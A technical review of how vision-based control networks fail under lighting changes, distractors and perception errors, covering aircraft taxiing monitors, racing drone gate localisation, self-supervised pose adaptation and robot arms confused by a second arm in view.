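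At 9 pm, the aircraft stayed on the runway from that start because the marking was too dark to mislead the network. To check this, the brighter morning version of the marking was blended into the night image, and the position error fell as the marking was made darker. But from a start near the left edge, 190 m along the runway, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning and left it at night, when the centreline itself was too dark.

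Darkness therefore removed one failure and added another elsewhere. A single success rate for each time of day could hide this, because the two changes would partly cancel out.

Failures can also come from image changes too small to correspond to any object in the scene. Julian and colleagues adjusted every image to the same average brightness, and their small network did well in ordinary runs between 9 am and 3 pm. Those hours left out the early morning, which had caused trouble for Boeing's network. The group then searched for sequences of pixel changes that would make the aircraft fail. One sequence, with changes of at most 0.028 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, sent the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. An optimiser chose these changes, so the failure is weaker evidence about ordinary operation than one caused by a shadow or a runway marking.

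### Run-time monitors and their false alarms

A run-time monitor checks the system while the aircraft is moving and can reject an image or hand control to a fallback. It has to catch dangerous images without rejecting too many harmless ones.

Păsăreanu and colleagues studied a monitor in a simplified model of the closed loop. They divided the offset into five classes and the heading into three, then counted the network's correct and incorrect classifications on 11,108 images. It classified 62% of offsets and 70% of headings correctly. They used the frequencies of these results in place of the camera and network in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities. Software could then calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within a given number of steps.

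The model does not account for distribution shift. It also draws an independent estimation error at every step, whereas a shadow or a misleading marking can stay in view for many frames and cause similar errors in each. A run of similar errors is more dangerous than the same number of unrelated ones, so the model could substantially underestimate the risk.

The monitor consisted of rules about the activity of units inside the network. The group extracted the rules from a separate set of 5,554 images. Every image in that set that matched a rule had an error of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. The monitor rejected 1,983 (18%) of the 11,108 images. Accuracy on the remaining images rose to 66% for offsets and 76% for headings, and the calculated risk fell. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many estimates of each kind the monitor rejected.

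| Estimate | Rejected when the class was wrong | Rejected when the class was right |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 1,125 of 4,178 (27%) | 858 of 6,930 (12%) |
| Heading | 1,143 of 3,333 (34%) | 840 of 7,775 (11%) |

The monitor missed about two thirds of the wrong headings, and more than 40% of the images it rejected had the right heading class. Not all of these were false alarms, because an estimate can be off by more than 5 degrees and still fall in the right class.

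The modelled system takes another picture after each rejection and gives up after ten rejections in a row. It almost never gives up, because each new picture in the model has an independent 82% chance of passing. A real camera would often take nearly the same picture again, so repeated rejections would be much more likely.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes a monitor that checks only the sequence of estimates, using a model of the controller and the aircraft's motion to determine which sequences are safe. In the coarsest version, if the aircraft starts on the centreline and the first estimate makes it turn right, the monitor stops it unless the next estimate makes it turn left. With this monitor, the modelled aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far. But the chance that the monitor stops it approaches 100% as the run gets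 longer, more slowly when the network is more accurate.

An incorrect estimate does not always lead to an accident, so Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, built a detector for images from states that eventually lead to one. They calculated the set of these states, called a backward reachable tube, for each of the 12 combinations of three runways, two times of day and two kinds of weather. For each combination, they rendered images from 20,000 random states and labelled each image as dangerous if its state was inside the tube. They then trained the detector, a neural network, to predict the label from the image alone.

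In tests at a new time of day, at the three training airports and two new ones, the detector caught between 90% and 97% of the dangerous images, with an overall accuracy between 90% and 98%. These figures imply that it flagged at most about 4% of the safe images at four of the airports and roughly 10% at San Francisco, one of the new airports. The test states were spread across the runway, so the false-alarm rate for an aircraft already following the centreline could be quite different.

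The detector also learned some of the difference between day and night. It flagged daytime images from near the runway's edge but not similar images at night, when the runway lights helped TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position.

The 2024 version by Chakraborty and colleagues adds a statistical guarantee on the share of failures that the detector catches. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the alarm threshold from labelled examples. Such guarantees normally require new images to come from the same distribution as those examples, and unfamiliar lighting can break this condition. A guarantee on detections also does not limit false alarms.

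Work on the taxiing task has continued. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a network that sorts simulated taxiing images into 15 states. *GUARDIAN* (2026) adds a safety filter against deliberate changes to the image, and demonstrates an attack that makes an aircraft without the filter break the safety limits.

Clearer recent figures on false alarms come from the related task of landing by camera. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests monitors on an image detector that made errors on about 20% of ordinary test images. One combination of monitors checked whether conditions were within the system's intended range and whether the image resembled the training data. With it, undetected errors fell to 12.7% of images, but the availability cost, which measures usable output lost through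 rejections, was 27.5%. On these figures, the combination rejected three to four good images for every bad one it caught. The check for unfamiliar images could also reject foggy images that the detector handled well.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback. For a taxiing aircraft, Gupta and colleagues suggest options such as stopping or handing over to a human operator. These mainly cause delay and expense, but an aircraft about to land cannot stop.

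## Racing drones that locate themselves by the gates

An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s can act on a wrong estimate for a second or two and still return to the centreline. In that time, a racing drone may pass two gates or hit one. Racing teams use the gates as landmarks. The drone finds a gate in its camera image, works out its position relative to that gate, and corrects its estimated position on a map of the track. If the network misjudges the gates in a new hall or under new lights, the whole position estimate can be wrong.

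### From gate corners to a corrected position

Between gates, the drone tracks its movement by visual-inertial odometry, which combines the motion of features in the camera image with measurements of acceleration and rotation. It adds each small movement to the last, so errors accumulate, which is called drift. Fast flight worsens drift by blurring the images.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe how their drone Swift corrects for drift:

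1. A neural network finds the corners of every visible gate.
2. A geometric calculation turns the corners into the drone's pose relative to each gate.
3. The system matches each detected gate to the closest gate on the map, which gives the drone's position on the track.
4. A Kalman filter, which weighs uncertain measurements against each other, updates its estimate of the drift and subtracts it from the odometry.

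In one dimension, the filter's correction is

new drift = old drift + K × (measured drift − old drift), with K = P/(P + R)

where P is the variance of the filter's current drift estimate and R is the variance of the gate measurement. If the standard deviations are 0.5 m and 0.25 m, K = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8, so one gate removes 80% of the disagreement. But if the gate measurement is wrong by 1 m, the same weight moves a correct position estimate by 0.8 m.

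Swift calculates R by repeating the geometric step with 20 sets of corners, each shifted slightly based on the detector's average error. Under unfamiliar light the real error could be much larger than that average, and the filter would then give bad measurements too much weight.

The gates on a track usually look the same. Swift's matching rule can still identify the right one as long as the drift is small compared with the distance between gates. With a larger drift, the system could match a correctly detected gate to the wrong place on the map and make the position error worse.

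A drone at racing speed has little time to correct such a mistake. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports a top speed of 28.23 m/s for the drone that won a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi. Its fastest two laps took 16.56 seconds, or about 0.8 seconds per gate, and each gate opening was 1.5 m wide. Suppose the drone is flying at top speed, 5 m from a gate, when a new image shows it is 1 m off line. It has 0.18 seconds left, and moving 1 m sideways in that time takes an acceleration of about 6.5 g. The motors can produce about 7 g in total, and the drone would have to tilt before they could push it sideways.

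### Random gates, backgrounds and lights in 2019

Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Drone Racing*, avoided drift by not using a map during flight. Their network takes one image and returns a flight direction and a speed. A conventional planner turns these into a short path and recalculates it with every new output. The system is now outdated for racing, since with a network trained on renders the drone flew its real track at only 2 m/s. The experiments are still useful because they vary lighting, background and gate appearance separately.

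The group trained the network on deliberately unrealistic renders. For each scene, they drew the background and floor textures from a set of 30 and the gate texture from a set of ten, mostly red and orange. They used five gate shapes in training and kept a sixth for testing. They varied the lighting by changing how much ambient light the background, floor and gates reflected and how much light they emitted.

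The simulated tests used ten new backgrounds resembling real places, along with new gates and lighting. The score was the share of gates passed, with 100% for five laps without a crash. A drone trained without random backgrounds passed no gates. With random backgrounds, adding either random gate shapes or random lighting improved the score modestly, and combining all three worked best. Randomisation improved the score by up to 300% compared with the group's earlier method.

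On a real track with four gates, the group compared this network with one trained on real images of the same track, recorded with four lamps on and with two lamps on. The two networks did about equally well under both conditions. With only one lamp on, the network trained on renders did better, by up to 36%. Each result is an average of ten runs.

Loquercio and colleagues measured errors on about 10,000 real images to find out which randomized factor mattered most for the transfer to reality. Random lighting reduced the error most and random gate shapes least. They attribute this to the simulated gates already looking much like the real ones, while the lighting was very different. Backgrounds were random in every version, so random lighting can help a great deal even when textures are already random. In Garcia's cube tests, by contrast, random lighting added almost nothing once textures were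 random.

Randomising the backgrounds also removed some useful information. A network trained on the real track could recognise background landmarks and use them to choose a direction when several gates or none were in view. The network trained on random backgrounds had to rely on patterns common to the training tracks, such as turning right when no gate was visible. Loquercio and colleagues expected this reliance to cause failures on a figure-eight track.

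One large network had a lower open-loop error on held-out images than a smaller one, but at high speed the smaller network completed more of the track because it processed images faster.

### Swift and its measured perception errors

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Later drones have flown faster with fewer sensors, but Swift's treatment of estimation errors is still unusually thorough. OpenAI had trained its robot-hand policies with random errors of a chosen size, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues measured the errors that Swift made in flight.

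They first flew the drone with poses from a motion capture system while recording its own odometry estimates. Three runs, about 50 seconds of flight in total, were enough. They then fitted nine Gaussian processes to the differences between the two, one for each component of position, velocity and attitude. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can generate many plausible error curves. The curves here depend on the drone's true state and persist over time, as drift does. In the aircraft model, errors were independent at every step, so a bad estimate could vanish at the next image.

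The group then continued training the control policy in simulation with these errors added, leaving the gate detector unchanged. They compared the retrained policy in simulation with three alternatives: a policy trained on perfect states, a policy trained with randomised observations and physics, and a controller following a precomputed fastest path. When the simulated errors were realistic, Swift's policy completed the track, but none of the alternatives completed a lap. The alternatives did better when given the same error data, but only Swift's policy finished reliably.

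This comparison favours Swift somewhat, because the test errors came from the same model as the training errors. The simulated errors also did not depend on how well each controller kept the gates in view. A policy trained on recorded errors might fly differently and so cause new ones. To check, Kaufmann and colleagues recorded the errors again with the new policy flying and repeated the training. In simulation, lap times changed by about 0.02 seconds and distances from the gate centres by about 9 cm, so one round seems to have been enough on that track.

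The error model is valid only for conditions like those of the recorded flights. Kaufmann and colleagues write that Swift's perception system relies on the environment looking as it did in training, and can fail if it doesn't. They contrast this with human pilots, who cope well with changes in lighting. They suggest training both the gate detector and the error model under varied conditions, although recording the errors requires motion capture each time.

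Swift could not detect its opponent. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the other drone and four from collisions with gates.

### Lighting, bad images and opponents in 2025

The Abu Dhabi competition of April 2025 allowed no motion capture and only one camera per drone. Bahnam and colleagues trained the winner's gate detector mostly on artificial images. They distorted pictures of gates to imitate different viewpoints and pasted them onto images of warehouses, car parks and empty halls. They shifted the colours of the gate and the background independently to imitate different lighting. The training set had one real image, labelled by hand, for every seven artificial ones.

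The detector faced its hardest test by accident, when electrical interference in a camera cable covered parts of the images with purple bars and shifted other parts. The share of corrupt images ranged from 8% to 75% across ten flights. The drone could complete the track with half its images damaged. In the flight with 75% corruption, it flew more than 25 m without a usable image, passed one gate and crashed into the next.

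Three checks let the drone tolerate damaged images. The network found no gates in the damaged parts of an image, a second step discarded corners that did not fit the expected gate, and the Kalman filter rejected measurements too far from its prediction. For a few metres, the drone could manage better with no measurement than with a false one. The last two checks depend on the current position estimate, so they could reject the correct gates if that estimate is already badly wrong.

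The flexible camera mount caused a different kind of shift, because the camera's angle changed after crashes and repairs. An error of 2 degrees misplaces a gate 10 m away by about 35 cm. To correct this, the group projected the mapped gates, whose shapes were known, into the recorded images and adjusted the estimated camera angles until the projections overlapped the detected gates as much as possible. In a test on real flight data with 2-degree errors in all three angles, the method came within about 1 degree of a conventional calibration.

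Unlike Swift's policy, MonoRace's control network does not account for errors in the state estimate. The simulator predicted real lap times well but crash rates less well. Bahnam and colleagues attribute the less accurate crash predictions to visual estimation errors that the simulation did not include.

Other teams adapted more directly to the place where they flew. In *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*, Azhari, Han and colleagues (2025) held the camera's exposure constant to keep the images consistent, and kept adding images from practice flights at the competition to their detector's training set. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone in a hangar where sunlight through the windows changed the lighting considerably. The group retrained the corner detector with images it collected there.

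In the race with four drones on the track at once, MonoRace caught up with slower competitors but could not detect them. It flew into one and finished third. Azhari's team finished second, although its top speed in the main time trial had been less than half of MonoRace's.

### Adaptation from the drone's own flights

Nano-drones have much less computing power available for robustness. They weigh less than 50 g, and according to Zango and Lan's *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), their onboard computing often has to run on less than 100 milliwatts. The large network that did best on the satellite photographs needed 32 watts. A small network that has to work in only one room may be a more realistic aim.

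In *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates*, Carlotti, Antonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate a gate's pose relative to the drone, using 75,000 simulated greyscale images. They augmented these images with blur, noise, darkened corners and random exposure. They then adapted the network using real images that came with the drone's odometry but no pose labels.

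The method uses the fact that the gate stands still. If the network places it 3 m ahead and the drone flies 1 m forward, the next estimate should be 2 m. For any two images of the gate, the loss is

L = MSE(P̂₁→₂, P̂₂)

where P̂₂ is the gate pose estimated from the second image, P̂₁→₂ is the pose estimated from the first image after correction for the drone's measured movement, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them.

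A one-dimensional case shows which errors the method can correct. Suppose the network returns kp + b when the true distance is p, and the drone moves forward by d. The estimates before and after the move differ by kd when they should differ by d, so the loss is (k − 1)²d². This is zero only when k = 1, so minimising it removes the kind of shrinkage that left the taxiing aircraft unable to return to its line. But b cancels out of the loss, so the network could consistently place the gate's centre half a metre to one side without penalty, and a drone that flew towards that point would hit the frame.

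Carlotti and colleagues acknowledge this and propose measuring the offset on a few images with known gate positions. In the published results, however, they calculated it from the true positions in the whole test set. They applied the same correction to every competing method, so the comparison is fair, but the position errors are probably somewhat lower than they would be with a real calibration. The correction does not affect the angle errors.

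The training data came from 60 recordings of 30 seconds each, about 51,000 images in total. A person flew the drone around the gate, keeping the gate in view. Motion capture supplied the true poses for a separate test set of 21,000 images. The table gives mean absolute errors.

| Method | Distance | Sideways | Height | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average test pose | 57.0 cm | 48.7 cm | 23.1 cm | 20.9° |
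| Renders only (zero-shot) | 51.6 cm | 41.0 cm | 24.5 cm | 33.5° |
| Renders only, with an edge filter on all images | 56.7 cm | 46.8 cm | 22.5 cm | 32.7° |
| Renders and real images, with matched internal features | 66.0 cm | 34.7 cm | 33.0 cm | 28.8° |
| Adjusted with odometry | 25.6 cm | 28.2 cm | 10.5 cm | 13.1° |

Before the adjustment, the network was barely better than always giving the same answer for position, and worse than that for angle. The adjustment raised the correlation between estimated and true angles from 5% to 82% and halved the error in distance. Ten recordings, or five minutes of flight, were enough to beat every alternative in the table, although the abstract gives the figure as ten minutes. Forty recordings worked nearly as well as all 60.

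The adjusted network still failed when much of the gate was outside the image or when the camera was at a shallow angle to it. The gate measured 100 by 80 cm, so an average sideways error of 28 cm is more than half the distance from its centre to its edge. Carlotti and colleagues had not yet used the estimates to steer a drone.

### When the scene changes again

Zero-shot transfer might have worked better with more varied renders, since Carlotti and colleagues describe no random backgrounds or lights in their simulated scenes. For the related task of estimating a person's pose, Crupi, Cereda and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Vision-depth Fusion CNNs for Robust Pose Estimation Aboard Autonomous Nano-quadcopters*, drew the background and floor from 20 textures, added 22 random objects, and made 25 altered versions of each render. On real images, their camera-only network was slightly more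 accurate along one horizontal axis than the same network trained on real images from a different laboratory. Adding a small depth sensor reduced the errors along the two horizontal axes to 46 and 26 cm. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the gate results, but training on real images from a different place evidently gave no great advantage.

The same limit probably applies to the adjusted gate network. Its training and test images came from one set of recordings, and Carlotti and colleagues did not test it in a second room or under new lighting. The closest evidence is from 2019, when the network trained on real images fell behind the randomised one when only one lamp was on. The adjustment also uses no renders, so the loss does nothing to preserve any tolerance of other scenes that the network had learned from them.

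If the scene changes, the drone can collect new data in a few minutes without motion capture. Someone still has to retrain the network and load it onto the drone, so this is practical between races but not during one. The odometry could also get worse in the dark, because it relies partly on an optical sensor that tracks the floor.

The consistency rule compares pose estimates with odometry, a separate measurement, so it can reveal a bad estimate without pose labels. The entropy method used for satellites lacks this check and could make a network more confident about a wrong outline. Carlotti and colleagues measured this disagreement with odometry on unlabelled validation flights to choose when to stop training. In principle, a drone could calculate it in flight to detect a change in lighting, although it would still miss a constant offset. The rule also requires a stationary target, so it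 would not work for another drone unless that drone's movements were known too.

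## A second robot or a crowd in the camera's view

Swift and MonoRace flew into other drones because they could not detect them. A robot can also detect another robot and mistake it for itself. If a fixed camera films a robot arm from the side, a second arm installed nearby will also appear in the picture. A network trained on images of one arm may then respond to the wrong arm, or to a mixture of the two.

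### What a network learns from scenes with one robot

When every training image shows exactly one robot, a rule that finds any robot gives the same training loss as a rule that finds the right one. Training therefore doesn't push the network towards the rule it will need when a second robot appears. The 2017 localiser had the same problem with objects when its training scenes contained no distractors.

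Many policies receive the robot's joint angles along with the image, and could in principle use them to identify which arm is the robot's. But when the training images show only one arm, the angles always match the image, so learning to compare the two doesn't reduce the training error.

The effect of a second arm depends partly on a step called pooling. A standard image network such as ResNet-18 turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each with a list of numbers, called features, that describe what the network found there. Pooling condenses the 49 cells into one list for the rest of the policy. Average pooling takes the mean of each feature over the grid, so a second arm alters the mean directly. Spatial softmax instead calculates where in the image each feature is strongest. If a feature has strength aᵢ in the cell at position uᵢ, the output is

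û = Σ wᵢuᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ)

Suppose one feature responds to grippers. The robot's own gripper is in column 2, an identical one is in column 6, and the other cells contribute almost nothing. If the feature is equally strong at both grippers, the output is column 4, where there is no gripper. If it is stronger by 2 at the second gripper, perhaps because of better lighting, that gripper gets 88% of the weight and the output moves to column 5.5. A small change in lighting could therefore move the estimate most of the way from one robot to the other.

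An obvious remedy is to render two robots in the training images. This is not enough if the input contains nothing to identify the right one. Suppose identical robots stand at A and B, and each is the intended one half the time. The expected squared error of an estimate ŝ is then

½|ŝ − A|² + ½|ŝ − B|²

which is smallest at the midpoint. With the robots 2 m apart, a perfectly trained network would be wrong by 1 m every time. More images of the same kind would not help. The network needs another clue, such as joint angles, a visible marker or a record of recent movements.

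### An identical arm beside the robot

In *Raising Body Ownership in End-to-End Visuomotor Policy Learning via Robot-Centric Pooling*, Zhuang, Kyrki and Kragic (2024) tested how a second arm affects end-to-end policies trained with one. Each policy controlled the gripper's velocity to reach for a can, using an image from a camera beside the robot, the joint angles and the gripper's pose.

Two of the policies used standard methods, one with spatial softmax pooling and the other with average pooling and R3M, a network pretrained on first-person videos of people. The third used the group's own method, robot-centric pooling. All three learned from 1,000 simulated and 200 real trajectories, none of which included a second robot. In the real tests, the group placed the can in 50 positions and ran each policy twice per position, once with a second arm hidden behind a divider and once with it in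 view. A trial succeeded if the robot got a firm grip on the can.

| Policy | Second arm hidden | Second arm in view |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial softmax | 90% | 14% |
| R3M with average pooling | 40% | 2% |
| Robot-centric pooling | 96% | 92% |

The drop from 45 successes to 7 with spatial softmax is far too large to be due to chance, but the drop from 48 to 46 with robot-centric pooling could easily be due to chance. Moving the divider also exposed a less orderly background, which may have caused some of the loss. The experiment doesn't show how much.

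Data augmentation had not protected the standard policies. Their training included random colour changes and random shifts of the image by up to 7% of its size, but neither adds another robot to the picture. Even when Zhuang and colleagues tested sideways shifts of the image, the spatial softmax policy did well only within about the range used in training.

The simulated tests varied the type of distractor and its position separately. The distractor was an identical arm, a different model of arm (a Franka Panda) or a large potted plant. The arms moved at random, while the plant stood still. Without a distractor, robot-centric pooling succeeded in 90% of trials, spatial softmax in 86% and R3M in 71%. The table gives the success rates with a distractor, in per cent, averaged over three training runs with 50 trials each.

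| Distractor | Policy | Behind, left | Behind, right | Beside | In front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical arm | Robot-centric | 62.7 | 86.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| | Spatial softmax | 57.3 | 50.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| | R3M | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Different arm | Robot-centric | 56.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 67.3 |
| | Spatial softmax | 62.7 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | R3M | 12.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plant | Robot-centric | 82.0 | 85.3 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
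| | Spatial softmax | 78.0 | 84.7 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| | R3M | 49.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 0.0 |

A plant in front of the robot reduced both standard policies' performance to zero, just as a second arm did. Confusion between two robots therefore can't be the whole explanation, and these policies seem to fail when any large unfamiliar object is in a prominent place. The identical arm also wasn't consistently worse than the different one, since spatial softmax and robot-centric pooling both averaged slightly lower with the different arm. Still, spatial softmax handled a plant behind the robot on the right but lost much of its performance when an arm stood there, so robots seem more disruptive than plants in some positions.

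Robot-centric pooling succeeded in most trials with every distractor, so the images still contained enough information to do the task. It did worst with an arm behind the robot on the left, where the two partly overlapped in the image. With the Franka in that position, spatial softmax did slightly better, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that the 7 × 7 grid is too coarse to separate overlapping arms. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, or roughly 36 cm at the centre of the simulated workspace.

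### Matching the image to the joint angles

Robot-centric pooling uses the joint angles to choose a part of the image. At each step, it works as follows:

1. An image network produces a key for each of the 49 cells, which is a list of numbers describing what is in that part of the picture.
2. A smaller network turns the joint angles and gripper pose into a query, a list of the same length.
3. The method scores each cell by how well its key matches the query.
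4. It keeps the cell with the highest score and discards the rest.
5. The policy receives the features of that one cell from a separate image network, along with the joint angles and gripper pose, and calculates the gripper's velocity.

The can is usually outside the chosen cell, so that cell alone may not contain enough information to guide a reach. The group therefore added two layers to the policy's image network so that each cell's features can draw on the entire image. As a result, a second robot can still affect the chosen cell's features.

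The matching has to be learned, and ordinary images of one robot would not teach it. For each training image, Zhuang and colleagues cut out the robot and pasted it onto two random backgrounds at different positions. They then cut another robot from a different training image and pasted it into one of the two pictures, leaving most of the first robot visible. Using the same joint angles for both pictures, the network calculates a summary of each, z and z⁺, in which well-matched cells count most. Training minimises

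−log [exp(z·z⁺/τ) / Σ exp(z·zᵢ⁻/τ)]

where the zᵢ⁻ are summaries of other training examples, up to 4,096 of them, and τ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss is low when the two pictures of the same robot have similar summaries and those of other examples are different. Since the backgrounds, the positions and the presence of the second robot all change between the two pictures, the joint angles are the most reliable way to keep the summaries similar.

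This training is also the main weakness of the comparison. The new method was trained on images with second robots and new backgrounds, while the paper reports no such training for the standard policies, so the improvement could come from the pooling, the pasted images or the combination. A useful control would have been to paste second robots into the spatial softmax policy's training images while keeping the correct velocities as labels. If that policy had then reached 80% or 90% with a second arm in view, ordinary data augmentation would have been enough.

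The joint angles also can't be used to tell apart two identical arms in the same pose. Zhuang and colleagues note that scores can be close when the other robot is in a similar configuration. They keep only the highest-scoring cell to avoid mixing the two robots, but that cell may belong to the wrong one. Comparing the movement seen across several images with the movement measured at the joints would help, because two arms rarely move in the same way for long. They leave this to future work.

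### Parked cars as landmarks

A distractor can affect the estimate even if it looks nothing like the robot. Sometimes it appears in the training images and later moves away. Mendez, Vowels and Bowden (2021) studied this in *Improving Robot Localisation by Ignoring Visual Distraction*, using real photographs from a vehicle that drove through a six-storey car park three times over two days. PoseNet, a network that estimates the camera's position from one image, can learn to associate a place with the cars parked there. The association becomes misleading when those cars leave or similar ones park elsewhere.

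Their remedy also used pasted objects. They pasted cars into ordinary photographs that had none and trained an encoder to produce nearly the same internal description of a picture with and without the pasted car. They then froze this encoder and trained a second network to estimate the vehicle's position from the description. In use, the system doesn't need the cars' locations as input.

In the first test, the networks were trained on one floor and then estimated positions on another with the same layout but different cars. The control, an encoder of the same type that was not trained to ignore cars, had median errors of 8.68, 8.66 and 13.74 m on the three drives, close to PoseNet's. The encoder trained to ignore cars had median errors of 6.87, 7.42 and 12.46 m. These are 9 to 21% lower, probably because it ignored cars. But the errors were still large, so most of the difficulty of moving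 to a new floor must have had other causes.

In the second test, the networks were trained on a single drive covering all six floors. On another drive that day, PoseNet's median error was between 1.64 and 1.74 m, depending on the camera, and the car-blind system's was between 0.99 and 1.09 m. On a drive the following day, PoseNet's error was 2.16 to 2.34 m and the car-blind system's was 1.61 to 1.74 m. Mendez and colleagues attribute the difference to PoseNet's reliance on cars, but this time they report no control with an ordinary encoder of the same type.

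Moved cars don't explain the change between days very well. If they were the main reason for PoseNet's worse results on the second day, the system that ignores cars should have lost less accuracy than PoseNet. It lost slightly more, with errors rising by 0.53 to 0.66 m, compared with 0.50 to 0.60 m for PoseNet. The cars may already have changed between the two drives on the first day, or something else in the building may have changed overnight.

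### Estimating the position of another robot

In some tasks the robot in view is the target, and the estimator has to locate it well enough for the observer to follow it. In *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance*, Murillo-González and Poveda (2022) simulated a follower that estimates its leader's position from small colour images. Both robots have to go around an obstacle.

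An obstacle makes small estimation errors more dangerous. At some positions, passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, and a smooth steering rule can get stuck there because small errors keep changing which side looks better. The paper's controller instead keeps to one side until the other is better by a set margin. It provably brings the vehicle close to its target without hitting the obstacle if the estimation error stays below a bound.

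The group tested one estimator trained on clear images and another trained on images with parts hidden, as clouds might hide them. The follower succeeded with both when parts of the images were hidden. This suggests that a tolerant controller can make up for some missing training data, but the paper published only plotted paths without error figures, so the evidence doesn't show how much the extra training helped. A second leader would be a harder test than a cloud because it could shift the estimate by the full distance between the leaders, which might be far beyond the bound that the proof requires.

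A drone in a swarm may have several others in view at once. Crupi, Giusti and Palossi (2024), in *High-throughput Visual Nano-drone to Nano-drone Relative Localization using Onboard Fully Convolutional Networks*, point out that an earlier network for the task returns only one position, so it can't handle several drones at once. Their network returns a 20 × 20 map of how likely the target is to be in each part of the image, and another map of its distance. A map can have more than one peak, which they argue makes their network suitable for several drones.

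The next step in their system removes that advantage by reducing the map to its centre of mass, much as spatial softmax does. If two equally visible drones were at opposite edges of the image, the system would place the target in the middle. It averages distance with the same weights, so if one drone were 1 m away and the other 3 m away, it would estimate 2 m, and the observer would follow a point where there is no drone.

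The paper's accuracy figures come from about 30,000 images of one target drone, and the flights comparing the network with the earlier one also used a single target, so neither tests the claim about several drones. To handle several drones, the system would have to extract each peak separately and then decide which peak belongs to which drone. Choosing the peak nearest each drone's last known position could work while the drones are well apart, much as Swift matched each detected gate to the nearest one on its map. It would be unreliable when two drones cross in the image.

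The other simple option is to take only the highest peak. Crupi and colleagues compared their network with an earlier one that does this, after adjusting the earlier network with about 8,000 images from their own room. The earlier network had a lower median error in the image, at 7.4 pixels against about 9, but a much worse R² for horizontal position, at −12% against 47%. R² penalises large misses heavily. A perfect estimator scores 100%, and one that always returns the average scores 0%. The group attributes the difference to how the two methods handle ambiguous images. The highest peak is usually precise but occasionally far off, while the centre of mass is less precise but avoids some of the largest errors. With two drones in view, every image would be ambiguous.

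### When a crowd also makes the task harder

Low success in a crowded scene can result from a harder task as well as from a failure of vision. The NoCrash driving benchmark of 2019 tests simulated cars in empty, regular and dense traffic, and counts a collision as a failure. A policy that drives well on empty roads but crashes in dense traffic may have misread the crowded images, or it may have detected every vehicle and braked too late. Dense traffic requires more waiting and braking than an empty road, so even a driver with perfect information would have more opportunities to crash.

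Added objects can cause a run to fail by misleading the estimator or by physically getting in the way. One way to tell which happened is to repeat the failed runs with the true positions in place of the estimates, as Fremont's group did with the taxiing aircraft. Another is to add objects that the camera can see but that cannot get in the way, such as cars parked well off the road. Zhuang's experiment is fairly clear on this point, because one of the policies could still do the task with the second arm present.

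The separation is harder in grasping tests. In *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys*, Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on toys made from simple shapes, then tested it on household objects. The policy receives an outline of the target object and uses only the image features inside it, which should prevent other objects from influencing those features. The table gives success rates in simulation after training on 2,500 demonstrations.

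| Scene | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Target alone | 80.0% |
| Target alone, light reduced to 40% | 78.7% |
| With an identical object | 74.1% |
| With one random object | 71.4% |
| With two to five random objects | 67.2% |

Extra objects did much more harm than dim light. An identical object did no more harm here than a random one, although the paper describes look-alikes as a particular challenge. With only 250 demonstrations, the two rates were within a point of each other. This is not surprising, because the simulator supplied the correct outline, which already identified the target. On the real robot, a detector and a separate program have to find the outline, and the look-alike tests did not include that step.

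When the policy is given the correct outline, the remaining loss probably comes more from the task itself than from confusing the target with another object. Other objects can hide part of the target or block the gripper, and the policy can't easily steer around them because it receives almost no information about anything outside the outline. The restriction that protects the policy from distractors may therefore make it more likely to hit them. Niu and colleagues don't report how often such collisions happened or give results for other policies in the same cluttered scenes.

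A scene graph keeps information about the other objects but represents each one separately. *SIR* (Mattes, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) represents each object in a simulated kitchen as a node with its own image features and position. In one version, the network scores the nodes and passes only the most relevant ones to the policy. Without added distractors, this version succeeded in 19.5% of trials over 24 tasks, compared with 14.8% for a policy that used whole images. Adding three to nine unfamiliar objects lowered the image-based policy's average success rate by 3.3% but hardly changed the scene-graph policy's. If the 3.3% means percentage points, the image-based policy lost more than a fifth of its successes.

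This robustness does not seem to come from removing irrelevant nodes. A version that kept every object in the graph was about as robust, whereas one that selected nodes without guidance on which objects mattered lost nearly as much performance as the image-based policy. Describing objects separately may be what helps, but a policy may also be unaffected by distractors because it ignores the scene altogether. On one door-closing task, the best version kept almost only the nodes for the robot itself and ignored the door. Mattes and colleagues conclude that it had learned a fixed movement that worked because the doors were usually in similar places. Robustness to clutter can therefore be a sign that a policy isn't using the camera much.

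Gaze is another way to limit what the policy uses. In *EyeRobot 2.0*, Hari, Kerr and colleagues (2026) train a robot to direct two simulated eyes at one object at a time, using images from a fixed stereo camera. The policy receives more detail near the point of gaze than elsewhere. A separate network chooses the next object to look at, and its reward is higher when the resulting view helps the policy predict the actions in human demonstrations.

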